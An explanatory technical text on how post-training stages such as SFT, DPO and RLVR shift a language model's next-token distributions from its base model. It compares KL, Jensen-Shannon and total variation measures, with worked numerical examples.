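# Measuring how far post-training moves a language model from its base

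## Base models, checkpoints and next-token distributions

A large language model starts as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant that answers questions, or a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. It usually runs in stages, and some developers publish the model's weights saved at the end of each stage. Each saved set of weights is a checkpoint.

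*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. Anyone can download the base model and three later checkpoints, one each after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The four generally answer the same prompt differently, which raises the question of how much each stage changed the model.

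The effect of post-training is easy to see in a model's outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then drifts into scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, replies "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds his dates in office and stops. Outputs from later stages of post-training differ more in form. Asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, the 70B Tülu 3 checkpoint after SFT wrote four paragraphs of prose. The checkpoint after DPO gave similar information at greater length, mostly in numbered lists with bold labels.

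None of this yields a number for how far post-training moved the model. To get one, it helps to look at the probabilities the model computes, at each step, for the next small piece of text.

### Tokens, prefixes and the probability of a response

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them, on the order of 100,000 in current models. Given some text, called the prefix, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The prefix consists of the prompt and any response tokens so far. Assistants usually receive the prompt inside a chat template, which adds special tokens to the prefix to mark who is speaking.

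A whole response gets its probability from these single steps. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. The last factor belongs to a special end token, which the University of Notre Dame's *Natural Language Processing* (2023), a set of course notes, writes out explicitly: a model that gives "Paris." a high probability but would then keep talking has not given the finished answer "Paris." a high probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per position.

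Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and an assistant gives "Paris" probability 0.5, then the full stop 0.9, then the end token 0.8. The response "Paris." has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. A base model, as Lambert notes, might instead continue with a list of similar questions about Germany and Italy. If it gives "Paris" probability 0.02 but gives the full stop and end token the same probabilities as the assistant does, the response has probability 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0144. This is 25 times lower, entirely because of the first token.

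All possible continuations of a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, every prefix is a node, and every node has one branch per vocabulary token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ paths after three steps, too many to list. The model defines the tree implicitly by computing the branch probabilities at any given node.

A program generates text by choosing one token at a time and appending it to the prefix. In sampling, it draws each token at random according to the next-token distribution, so two runs from one prompt can differ. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes greedy decoding as the simplest strategy. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, but this may not produce the most probable response. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.4, while another first token has probability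 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first token at 0.6 and produces a response with probability 0.24, missing the one with probability 0.36.

Post-training adjusts a single set of weights, which determines the model's next-token probabilities in every context. Training on an arithmetic example can therefore change the probabilities in a conversation about gardening, even in a context that never appeared in any training text.

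### What SFT, DPO and RLVR do to the weights

SFT trains on example responses. At each position of an example, the optimizer updates the model's weights to make the example's next token more probable. The loss is the one from pretraining, $-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, except that it normally counts only the response tokens. The steps are also smaller. Lambert gives a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for pretraining OLMo 2 and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for its SFT. The loss does not refer to the base model, which is only the starting point for training, so standard SFT has no penalty on KL divergence (the expected log ratio between two distributions' probabilities) from a reference model.

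DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint it started from, and maximizes the average of

$$\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right),$$

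where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two log ratios counts, so the objective can improve while the preferred response loses probability, provided that the rejected one loses more. There is no separate KL term in the formula. As *Tulu 3* (2024) sets out, DPO is a way of optimizing a reinforcement learning objective that does contain one, and $\beta$ is that objective's penalty coefficient. The restraint is there, but only implicitly, through the ratios to the reference model.

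In RLVR the model writes responses and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer to a mathematics problem. The optimizer then makes high-reward responses more probable. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and subtracted a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ in the final run of the 8B model. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) includes a similar KL term in the objective of GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Olmo 3 builds on GRPO but omits the term to allow less restricted updates, and Ettinger and colleagues report that this did not destabilize training. According to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the large 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also omit it. When his group trained agents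 to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero.

An RLVR run may or may not include a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If it does, the reference is normally the checkpoint that entered the stage, not the base model. When an RLVR run starts from a DPO checkpoint, its logged KL curve therefore leaves out the changes made by SFT and DPO.

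### Teacher forcing and free generation

Two models can be compared using free generation or teacher forcing. In free generation, each model continues from its own tokens. In teacher forcing, an evaluator feeds each model a fixed text and records its next-token distribution at each position, regardless of what the model would have written there. The name comes from training, where the correct earlier tokens serve as input. RBC Borealis' tutorial *neural natural language generation* contrasts this with ordinary use, in which only the model's own earlier tokens are available.

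Lambert's question about the president shows the difference. The table counts words and commas as tokens and omits the chat template. The fixed text for teacher forcing is Tülu 3's answer.

| Response position | Base model writes | Tülu 3 writes | Response text both models receive under teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bush | Bush | George W. |
| 4 | , | was | George W. Bush |
| 5 | the | the | George W. Bush was |
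| 6 | governor | president | George W. Bush was the |

Under free generation, the two models write the same tokens until position 4, where the base model writes a comma and Tülu 3 writes "was". After that, one is continuing "George W. Bush," and the other "George W. Bush was", so the fact that both write "the" at position 5 is no evidence that they agree. The contrast between "governor" and "president" at position 6 doesn't show what training did there either, since different earlier tokens would produce such a contrast even in a single model. This effect of earlier tokens on later ones is called path dependence.

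Teacher forcing removes this problem by giving both models the same fixed text. At position 4, we can read how much probability the base model gives to "was" and to the comma. The text then continues with "was" for both models, so they still have the same context at position 5. The method is also repeatable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of whether a model's probabilities reveal its training data, scored every model on the same token IDs at the same positions, using no random numbers. When the study scored a model twice, the results for each document were identical. The drawback is that someone has to choose the text, and one of the models might almost never have written it.

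### Four things that can move

"How far did the model move?" can refer to any of four objects.

- **Weights**: the numbers that training adjusts. One can subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's and compute the size of the difference.
- **Internal activations**: the states that the network computes at each layer and position on the way to an output.
- **Next-token distributions**: the probabilities at a given prefix.
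- **Finished texts**: the responses that come out, along with their length, style and correctness.

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared activations with answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. He trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations, to tell whether a German text came from a human or an AI. The probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering $d'$, a measure of how well answers separate two classes regardless of any bias towards one of them, by 0.34. Post-training helped with true and false statements containing negations. Probes separated these almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use the information in their answers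 until they were post-trained. In a separate training study, 2,000 labelled examples shifted the answers, while the probe results at the positions of the text changed little. This evidence concerns a few specific properties, and other researchers cannot rerun the German part because the texts are not public. It is still enough to show that a change in answers is not a direct measure of a change in what the model represents.

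The size of a weight change is an even less reliable guide to the change in output. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ moves the logits at a prefix by roughly $J \Delta\theta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each logit to each weight. This product depends on the direction of $\Delta\theta$ as well as its size, and $J$ is different at every prefix. Some large changes have no effect on the output. For example, the last matrix of the network has one row per vocabulary token. If the model does not also use this matrix to read its input, adding the same vector to every row, however long the vector, shifts all logits by the same amount. Softmax cancels this shift, so the probabilities stay the same.

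A small change in the next-token distribution can also have a large effect on the response. Suppose the two leading tokens at some node have logits 0.01 apart. An update that moves their difference by 0.02 in the right direction swaps their order. The two tokens only trade shares of about 50.25% and 49.75% of their combined probability, but greedy decoding now takes the other branch, and the rest of the response may be entirely different. Conversely, a large change can leave the greedy choice the same. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, greedy decoding still picks it.

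From here on, "how far the model moved" means how much its next-token distributions or finished texts changed. Users encounter these outputs, and they can be compared between any two checkpoints that share a vocabulary, regardless of how the model changed internally.

### Two choices behind every measurement

A model has a next-token distribution for every possible prefix, and any measurement covers only a tiny fraction of those prefixes. The measured size of a shift therefore depends on which prefixes are used and on the choice of divergence, the formula that turns two distributions into one number.

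*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models trained with two RLVR recipes, DAPO and SimpleRL, against their base models. It measures Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which is symmetric and bounded, on prefixes from the RL-trained models' own responses to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. More than 83% of positions under DAPO showed almost no divergence, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. These percentages do not cover the prefixes that the base models would have generated on the same problems.

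*Rebellious Student* (2026) also computes JS divergence along the fine-tuned model's responses, but on 30 problems that the base model had solved at most twice in eight attempts. It classes a position as high-divergence when the value exceeds 0.1. Hard problems probably show more change than easy ones, so two studies may report shares of high-divergence positions that are not comparable, even if they apply the same formula to text from the same kind of model.

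With KL divergence, the two choices depend on each other, because the divergence is an average over tokens sampled from one of the two models. The code in Lambert's lecture samples responses from the model in training, scores the same tokens under that model and under the reference, and sums the differences in log probability. Averaged over many responses, this sum estimates the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference. If the same code scores text sampled from the reference model, the average estimates the negative of the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

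## Comparing two distributions at one position

Given the same prefix, the base model and a post-trained model each assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Researchers compare the two distributions with several measures, which can rank the sizes of two changes differently. To see why, suppose the prompt is again "What is the capital of France?" and the vocabulary contains only "What" (the start of another question), "The" and "Paris". The base model gives these tokens probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The post-trained model, called "tuned" in the formulas, gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Below, $q_i$ is the base model's probability for token $i$ and $p_i$ is the tuned model's.

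### KL divergence in both directions

The KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model, KL(tuned‖base), is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Each term is the log ratio of a token's probabilities under the two models, weighted by its probability under the tuned model. "What" contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ −0.22, "The" contributes 0.01, and "Paris" contributes 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.01) ≈ 3.51. The sum is about 3.30. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives KL(base‖tuned) ≈ 1.92, almost all of it from "What", which lost most of its probability.

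*Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët, Harremoës and Topsøe, 2008) describes KL divergence in terms of codes. The best code for the base model's output gives token $i$ a codeword of length $-\ln q_i$, so common tokens get short codewords. If the tokens come from the tuned model instead, this code is longer than necessary by an average of KL(tuned‖base) per token.

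The two directions of KL divergence are sensitive to different changes. KL(tuned‖base) is large when the tuned model often produces tokens that the base model considered improbable. KL(base‖tuned) is large when post-training has nearly eliminated tokens that the base model often produced. A reported "KL divergence" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper gives the direction.

KL divergence has no upper limit in either direction. If the base model gave "Paris" a probability of exactly zero, KL(tuned‖base) would be infinite. This rarely happens with full distributions, because softmax gives every token a positive probability, at least before rounding, but it happens easily once software has cut off the improbable tokens.

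### JS divergence and total variation distance

JS divergence avoids the infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

In the example, $m$ is (0.50, 0.095, 0.405). The KL divergence from $m$ is about 0.39 for the tuned model and 0.49 for the base model. JS is their average, about 0.44, and stays the same if the two models are swapped.

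JS can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693 because of how $m$ is defined. Since $m_i$ is at least half of $p_i$, the ratio $p_i/m_i$ is at most 2, and no log ratio in the formula exceeds ln 2. The average of the two KL terms therefore can't exceed ln 2 either, and it equals ln 2 only when no token has nonzero probability under both models.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide which model writes the next token, then shows you only the token. JS is the average amount of information the token gives you about the flip. A fair coin flip contains one bit of information, so JS is at most one bit. Briët and colleagues express the same idea as the transmission rate of a channel whose input is the choice of distribution.

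Total variation distance is simpler:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of tokens. The tuned model starts with "The" or "Paris" 90% of the time, and the base model does so 10% of the time. No other set of tokens has a wider gap, so the distance is 0.80.

Total variation treats a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60, while KL and JS give more weight to the first because the ratio is larger. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, with KL in natural-log units. A small KL therefore guarantees a small total variation, but the converse is false. If training moves 0.01 of probability onto a token whose base probability was $10^{-12}$, total variation is only 0.01, but this token alone adds about 0.23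 to KL(tuned‖base).

### Measures of the chosen token

Some measures use only the token that the tuned model chose ("Paris" in the example) or only the top of the two lists. They take less compute and are easier to explain.

The probability ratio $p(y)/q(y)$ is how many times more probable the chosen token $y$ became. For "Paris" it is 0.80/0.01 = 80, and its natural logarithm is about 4.38. KL(tuned‖base) is the average of this log ratio over tokens drawn from the tuned model. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.0008 is also a factor of 80, but a reader of the model's output would hardly ever notice it.

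In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer greedily, gave the base model the same prefix at each position, and recorded the chosen token's rank in the base model's distribution (its base rank). They called a position unshifted if the base rank was 1, marginal if it was 2 or 3, and shifted if it was above 3. Base rank ignores the size of the probabilities, but they also tracked the chosen token's base probability and the KL divergence.

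Lin and colleagues describe a marginal token as one that the base model is still likely to sample. In the example, "Paris" has base rank 3 and counts as marginal, although the base model would produce it only once in a hundred draws. Even the second-ranked token can be rare when the base model is very confident, while a tenth-ranked token may be an ordinary choice when the model is uncertain.

Top-k overlap compares the two models' lists of the $k$ most probable tokens. *Sparse but Critical* defines it as the number of tokens the lists share, divided by $k$. The order within the lists doesn't matter. In the example, the overlap is 0 for $k = 1$. For $k = 2$ it is one half, because the base model's list is "What" and "The", while the tuned model's list is "Paris" and either "What" or "The", which are tied for second.

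The table gives the values for the example. Its last column uses a different base model, which assigns the three tokens probabilities 0.9099, 0.09 and 0.0001. KL and JS are in natural-log units.

| Measure | Question | Base probability of "Paris" is 0.01 | Base probability of "Paris" is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(tuned‖base) | How much longer than necessary is a code built for the base model when the tuned model writes? | 3.30 | 6.98 |
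| KL(base‖tuned) | How much longer than necessary is a code built for the tuned model when the base model writes? | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| JS | How much does one token reveal about which model wrote it? | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Total variation | How far apart can the two models' probabilities for a set of tokens be? | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Probability ratio | How many times more probable is the chosen token after training? | 80 | 8,000 |
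| Base rank | Where did the chosen token stand in the base model's order? | 3 | 3 |
| Top-2 overlap | What share of their two leading tokens do the models have in common? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### What happens when the new token was very improbable

In the last column, the base model is a hundred times less likely to write "Paris". KL(tuned‖base) more than doubles, from 3.30 to 6.98, while JS rises by only about 0.03. If the base probability fell to zero, KL would become infinite, but JS would increase only from 0.4639 to 0.4644.

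A single position with an extreme log ratio can dominate an average KL over thousands of positions. If the ratio is extreme because of a tiny, unreliable base probability, such as one that software filled in for a missing value, the average mostly reflects an error. JS limits how much any one position can affect the average, which can be a reason to prefer it.

KL can be preferable for checking whether training made a model produce things that the base model would practically never write. A token with a base probability of 0.01 would turn up in a few hundred samples from the base model, while one with a base probability of 0.0001 would take about ten thousand samples to appear once. JS gives nearly the same value for both, because a token's contribution to JS levels off as its base probability approaches zero. For "Paris", the ratio $p_i/m_i$ is already 1.98 at a base probability of 0.01,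 and it can never exceed 2. A simple remedy is to report the chosen token's base probability next to JS.

### The square root of JS is a distance

A metric is a distance in the mathematical sense. It is zero only between identical objects, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. KL fails both the symmetry condition (it is 3.30 in one direction and 1.92 in the other) and the triangle inequality.

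Suppose there are only two tokens, and the probability of one of them is 0.50 in the base model, 0.25 after SFT and 0.10 after DPO. KL(base‖SFT) is about 0.14 and KL(SFT‖DPO) is about 0.09, but KL(base‖DPO) is about 0.51, more than twice their sum. JS without the square root has the same problem. It is 0.034 and 0.020 for the two steps, but 0.102 for the direct comparison. Its square root is 0.184 and 0.141 for the steps and 0.319 for the direct comparison, which is just below the sum of 0.325, as the triangle inequality requires.

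Dominik Endres and Johannes Schindelin proved that the square root of JS is always a metric, according to Briët and colleagues. In the abstract of *A new metric for probability distributions* (2003), Endres and Schindelin note that the square root of the chi-squared distance, which is built from squared differences in probability, approximates their metric when the distributions are close. For small shifts, doubling every change in probability therefore roughly doubles the square root of JS and quadruples JS. Briët and colleagues also prove a stronger result: one can represent probability distributions as points in a (possibly infinite-dimensional) Euclidean space so that the straight-line distance between any two points is the square root of their JS divergence. This justifies geometric methods, such as drawing a map of checkpoints, which lack this justification when the input is KL.

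### Nats, bits and square roots

KL and JS are in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. Dividing a value in nats by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to bits, so the example's JS of 0.44 nats is 0.63 bits, and its KL(tuned‖base) of 3.30 nats is 4.76 bits. Total variation, ranks and overlaps have no such unit.

Suppose a paper reports a JS of 0.63, computed in base 2, without stating the unit. A reader who assumes nats will compare it with the ceiling of 0.693 and conclude that the shift is about 91% of the maximum, when it is actually 63%, because the ceiling in bits is 1. Thresholds have the same problem. A cutoff of 0.1 bits is only 0.069 nats, so a study that uses it will count more positions as changed than one that uses 0.1 nats on the same data. A JS value above 0.693 cannot be in nats, but KL has no ceiling, so a KL value can't be used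 to rule out nats in this way.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a function that computes the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. For the example, it returns about 0.66 in natural-log units and about 0.79 in base 2. Anyone who mistakes 0.66 for the divergence in nats will think that the two models hardly overlap. A divergence threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a distance of about 0.32.

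### What truncation does to each measure

The formulas require both full distributions, which are often unavailable. A study may drop improbable tokens to match how the model generates text, or an API may return only a short list of log probabilities.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. It sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales those it kept to sum to 1. With $p = 0.7$, only "What" remains in the example's base model and only "Paris" in the tuned model. JS rises from 0.44 to its maximum of 0.69 nats, total variation rises to 1, and KL becomes infinite in both directions. The probability ratio for "Paris" has a zero in the denominator. The base rank of "Paris" is still 3 if the evaluator reads it before truncation, but the token has no rank afterwards.

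Truncation can also hide a difference. If post-training shifts the probabilities of two tokens from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.72 and 0.28, the JS divergence between the full distributions is about 0.05 nats. Truncating at 0.7 leaves only the first token in both distributions, so the JS divergence becomes zero.

Top-p truncation can turn a small change in probability near the cutoff into a large JS divergence. Suppose the leading token has probability 0.69 in the base model and 0.71 in the tuned model, and a second token has the rest. The JS between the full distributions is about 0.0002. With $p = 0.7$, the base model keeps both tokens and the tuned model keeps only the first, which raises JS to about 0.12. A study with a high-divergence threshold of 0.1 would include this position. The truncated value is valid for comparing what the two samplers can write, since only the base model's sampler can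 produce the second token, but it is misleading as a measure of how far training moved the underlying probabilities.

An API that lists only the top $k$ tokens causes a different problem, because the missing probabilities are unknown rather than zero. Top-$k$ overlap can still be computed exactly from the lists, and the base model's top three tokens are enough to sort a position into the classes that Lin and colleagues use. The base rank of an unlisted token is known only to be greater than $k$.

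An unlisted token's probability can't exceed the lowest probability on the list or the total probability left over. If the base model's list gives "What" 0.90 and "The" 0.09, then "Paris" can have at most 0.01, and the probability ratio is at least 80. In a real vocabulary, thousands of tokens share the leftover probability, so the true ratio may be far higher.

KL, JS and total variation also have lower bounds. The evaluator keeps the tokens that appear on both lists and merges everything else into one token called "other", which never increases any of these measures. Suppose the base model's list is "What" and "The", and the tuned model's is "Paris" and "What". Only "What" is on both lists. The base model gives it a probability of 0.90 and the tuned model gives it 0.10, so "other" gets 0.10 and 0.90. From these numbers, KL(tuned‖base) is at least 1.76 nats (the true value is 3.30) and JS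 is at least 0.37 nats (the true value is 0.44). Total variation is still 0.80. KL falls the most because merging hides how improbable "Paris" was under the base model.

A common but less safe shortcut is to drop the unlisted tokens and rescale. The SciPy function rescales automatically when the inputs don't sum to 1. Given only the probabilities for "What" and "The", (0.90, 0.09) and (0.10, 0.10), it returns a distance of about 0.33 instead of 0.66 because the token that changed most is missing.

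The other shortcut is to replace a missing probability with a small constant, but KL then depends on which constant the evaluator chooses. If the base model's probability for "Paris" is missing, KL(tuned‖base) is about 10.7 nats with a constant of $10^{-6}$ and about 18.0 nats with $10^{-10}$. JS is 0.46 in both cases.

### Why some studies choose JS

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba) gives three reasons for using JS instead of KL. JS is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose. It lies between 0 and log 2, so extreme values can't dominate the averages. And it remains defined when one distribution gives zero probability to a token that the other can produce. The team considers this last property especially important in practice, because memory limits often prevent researchers from retrieving the whole distribution and KL may be undefined for distributions truncated by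 top-p.

The team needed this property because it computed JS on truncated distributions, to reflect what the models could actually generate. It sampled responses to AIME mathematics problems with $p = 0.7$ and a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unscaled. To check the effect of truncation, it kept the sampling at 0.7 but computed JS from estimates of the full distributions, and it also repeated the truncated analysis with $p$ at 0.8 and 0.9. The vast majority of positions still had a JS near zero. This is good evidence that truncation did not create the overall pattern, but weaker evidence about individual positions near the 0.1 threshold, which can change class without changing the overall curve much.

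Yan, Wu and Le (2026) chose JS for similar reasons in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, which compares one model under two prompts. They measured how hints about a user's race, gender or age in a conversation change the distribution of the first token when the model then recommends films. The first piece of a film title may have substantial probability after one conversation and almost none after the other, which can make KL arbitrarily large. In the high-divergence cases they inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for more than 90% of the JS.

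That result is encouraging for anyone working with short lists, but an API's top 20 tokens might not capture 90% of the JS between two checkpoints. Yan and colleagues had the full distributions and compared prompts rather than stages of training. Also, the tokens that contribute most to JS may not all be on either model's list.

Symmetry is a weaker reason to prefer JS for post-training than for many other comparisons. Training starts at the base model and ends at the tuned one, so the direction is meaningful, and the two KL values can help distinguish new tokens from lost ones. KL also adds up across the positions of a response, while ordinary JS does not. JS is the safer choice for averaging over many positions, especially with truncated data. KL or the log ratio is more useful for finding tokens that the base model would almost never have written.

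### Same top token, different distribution

Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the tuned model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The top token is the same, so its base rank is 1 and the position counts as unshifted, but JS is about 0.23 nats and total variation is 0.58. Greedy decoding picks the same token from both models at this position, but under sampling the base model picks one of the other two tokens 60% of the time and the tuned model only 2%.

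KL(base‖tuned) is 1.69 nats, larger than KL(tuned‖base) at 0.81, because training mostly removed alternatives. The order was reversed in the "Paris" example, where training promoted a token that had been rare.

This happens in real models. At about 30% of the positions where *Sparse but Critical* found a JS above 0.1, the RL-trained model and the base model had the same top token. The RL-trained model's top token was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of these positions under the DAPO recipe and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Positions where it was in the top three count as unshifted or marginal by base rank. The analysis used truncated distributions by default, so some of the 30% may be positions near the cutoff, where a small increase in the top token's probability removes other tokens from the distribution.

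### Near-synonyms that swap places

The opposite disagreement occurs when two tokens are almost tied. If "big" and "large" have probabilities 0.46 and 0.44 in the base model and 0.44 and 0.46 in the tuned model, the top token changes. Base rank is then 2 and top-1 overlap is 0, but JS is only about 0.0002 nats.

All these measures treat tokens as unrelated labels, so replacing a word with a synonym counts as much as replacing it with its opposite if the probabilities are the same. Suppose a stronger swap, in which "big" falls from 0.90 to 0.05, "large" rises from 0.05 to 0.90, and the remaining 0.05 stays where it was. JS is about 0.46 nats, the same as when "Paris", with a base probability of 0.0001, replaced "What". KL(tuned‖base) distinguishes the two cases, at 2.46 nats against 6.98, but only because "large" had a higher base probability than "Paris".

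Discarding such swaps as harmless is risky because, through path dependence, even a swap of synonyms can change the rest of a response. *Sparse but Critical* replaced some of an RL-trained model's tokens at high-divergence positions with tokens sampled from the base model. The replacements were mostly plausible, and some were interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems still fell as the number of replacements grew. The experiment did not test synonyms separately, so we don't know how much of the loss came from them.

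## From single positions to whole responses

A response can contain thousands of positions, so a study has to combine their values, usually by adding or averaging them. If the text is sampled from model P, the values of KL(P‖Q) at each position add up, on average, to the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. This is not true of JS divergence.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose only three responses exist: "Paris", "What is" and "What about". The tuned model starts with "Paris" with probability 0.8 and "What" with probability 0.2. The base model starts with "Paris" with probability 0.2 and "What" with probability 0.8. After "Paris", both models stop. After "What", the tuned model writes "is" or "about" with probability 0.5 each, while the base model writes "is" with probability 0.9 and "about" with probability 0.1. Both models then stop.

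### The chain rule for KL divergence

Let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities that the tuned and base models give to a whole response $y$, leaving the prompt out of the notation. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum:

$$\ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The KL divergence between the two response distributions, KL(tuned‖base), is the average of the left side over responses sampled from the tuned model. To average a term on the right, first hold the prefix fixed and average over the tokens that the tuned model might write next. This gives the KL divergence at that prefix. Then average over the prefixes that the tuned model writes. The result is the chain rule:

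$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big).$$

The end token counts as a position, and nothing after it contributes. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give an equivalent sum over all possible prefixes, each weighted by its probability under the first model. With many prompts, the usual figure is the average across them.

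In the example, KL(tuned‖base) is 0.83 nats at the first position, 0 after "Paris" and 0.51 after "What". The tuned model writes "What" 20% of the time, so the total is 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.51 ≈ 0.93 nats. Applying the KL formula directly to the three responses gives the same value.

The definition of KL between responses specifies which model writes the text. "What" appears 80% of the time in the base model's text, so the same per-position values computed along that text total 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.51 ≈ 1.24 nats. This equals neither KL(tuned‖base) nor KL(base‖tuned), which is 1.13 nats. Per-token KL along text written by humans or a third model may be useful, but it doesn't measure the divergence between the two models' responses.

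If the evaluator instead averages log ratios of the sampled tokens, the direction of the KL divergence depends on which model generated the text, as Lambert points out. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, a study of how well reasoning skills survive later training, Sheikh (2026) scored the base model's solutions under both models. He averaged $\ln q - \ln p$ over the solutions' tokens, which estimates KL(base‖tuned) per token.

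Training logs can also understate the KL on average when responses come from slightly outdated weights. To save time, reinforcement learning software often generates a large batch of responses and updates the model several times before generating more. Amini and colleagues examined the usual estimator in open-source implementations of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It reweights the old samples to represent the current model, but its log ratio still compares the old model with the reference. Its expected value is therefore lower than the KL of the current model from the reference by the KL of the current model from the outdated one.

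### The chain rule for JS divergence

The coin flip from before can also decide which model writes a whole response instead of one token. JS is then the average amount of information that the response gives a reader about the flip. *A Tight Composition Theorem for the Randomized Query Complexity of Partial Functions* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) uses this identity in a proof about randomized algorithms. The reader can collect the information token by token, counting for each token only what it adds to what the earlier tokens revealed.

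Before the first token, each model is equally likely to be the writer. After a prefix, the odds have changed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tuned model wrote the prefix $y_{<t}$ is

$$w_t = \frac{p(y_{<t})}{p(y_{<t}) + q(y_{<t})}.$$

The information in the next token is then a JS divergence with unequal weights. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) sets out this general form, in which each distribution has its own weight. For two models,

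$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}^{w}(p, q) = w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m_w) + (1-w)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m_w), \qquad m_w = w p + (1-w) q.$$

Adding up the information from all positions gives the chain rule for JS:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim m} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{JS}}^{w_t}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}),\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $m$ is the equal mixture of whole responses, in which the coin chooses one model and that model writes the entire response. The two models' weights are guaranteed to be one half only at position zero, the first response position, where the prefix is just the prompt.

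In the example, the first position contributes 0.193 nats. Half of the mixture's responses begin with "What", and each of these has a 0.2 probability of coming from the tuned model. With weights of 0.2 for the tuned model and 0.8 for the base, the JS at the second position is 0.073. The total is 0.193 + 0.5 × 0.073 ≈ 0.229 nats, which matches the JS computed directly from the three responses.

With equal weights, the JS after "What" would be 0.102 instead of 0.073. Adding up the equal-weight values gives 0.213 along the tuned model's text, 0.274 along the base model's text and 0.244 along text from the mixture, none of which equals the JS between the responses.

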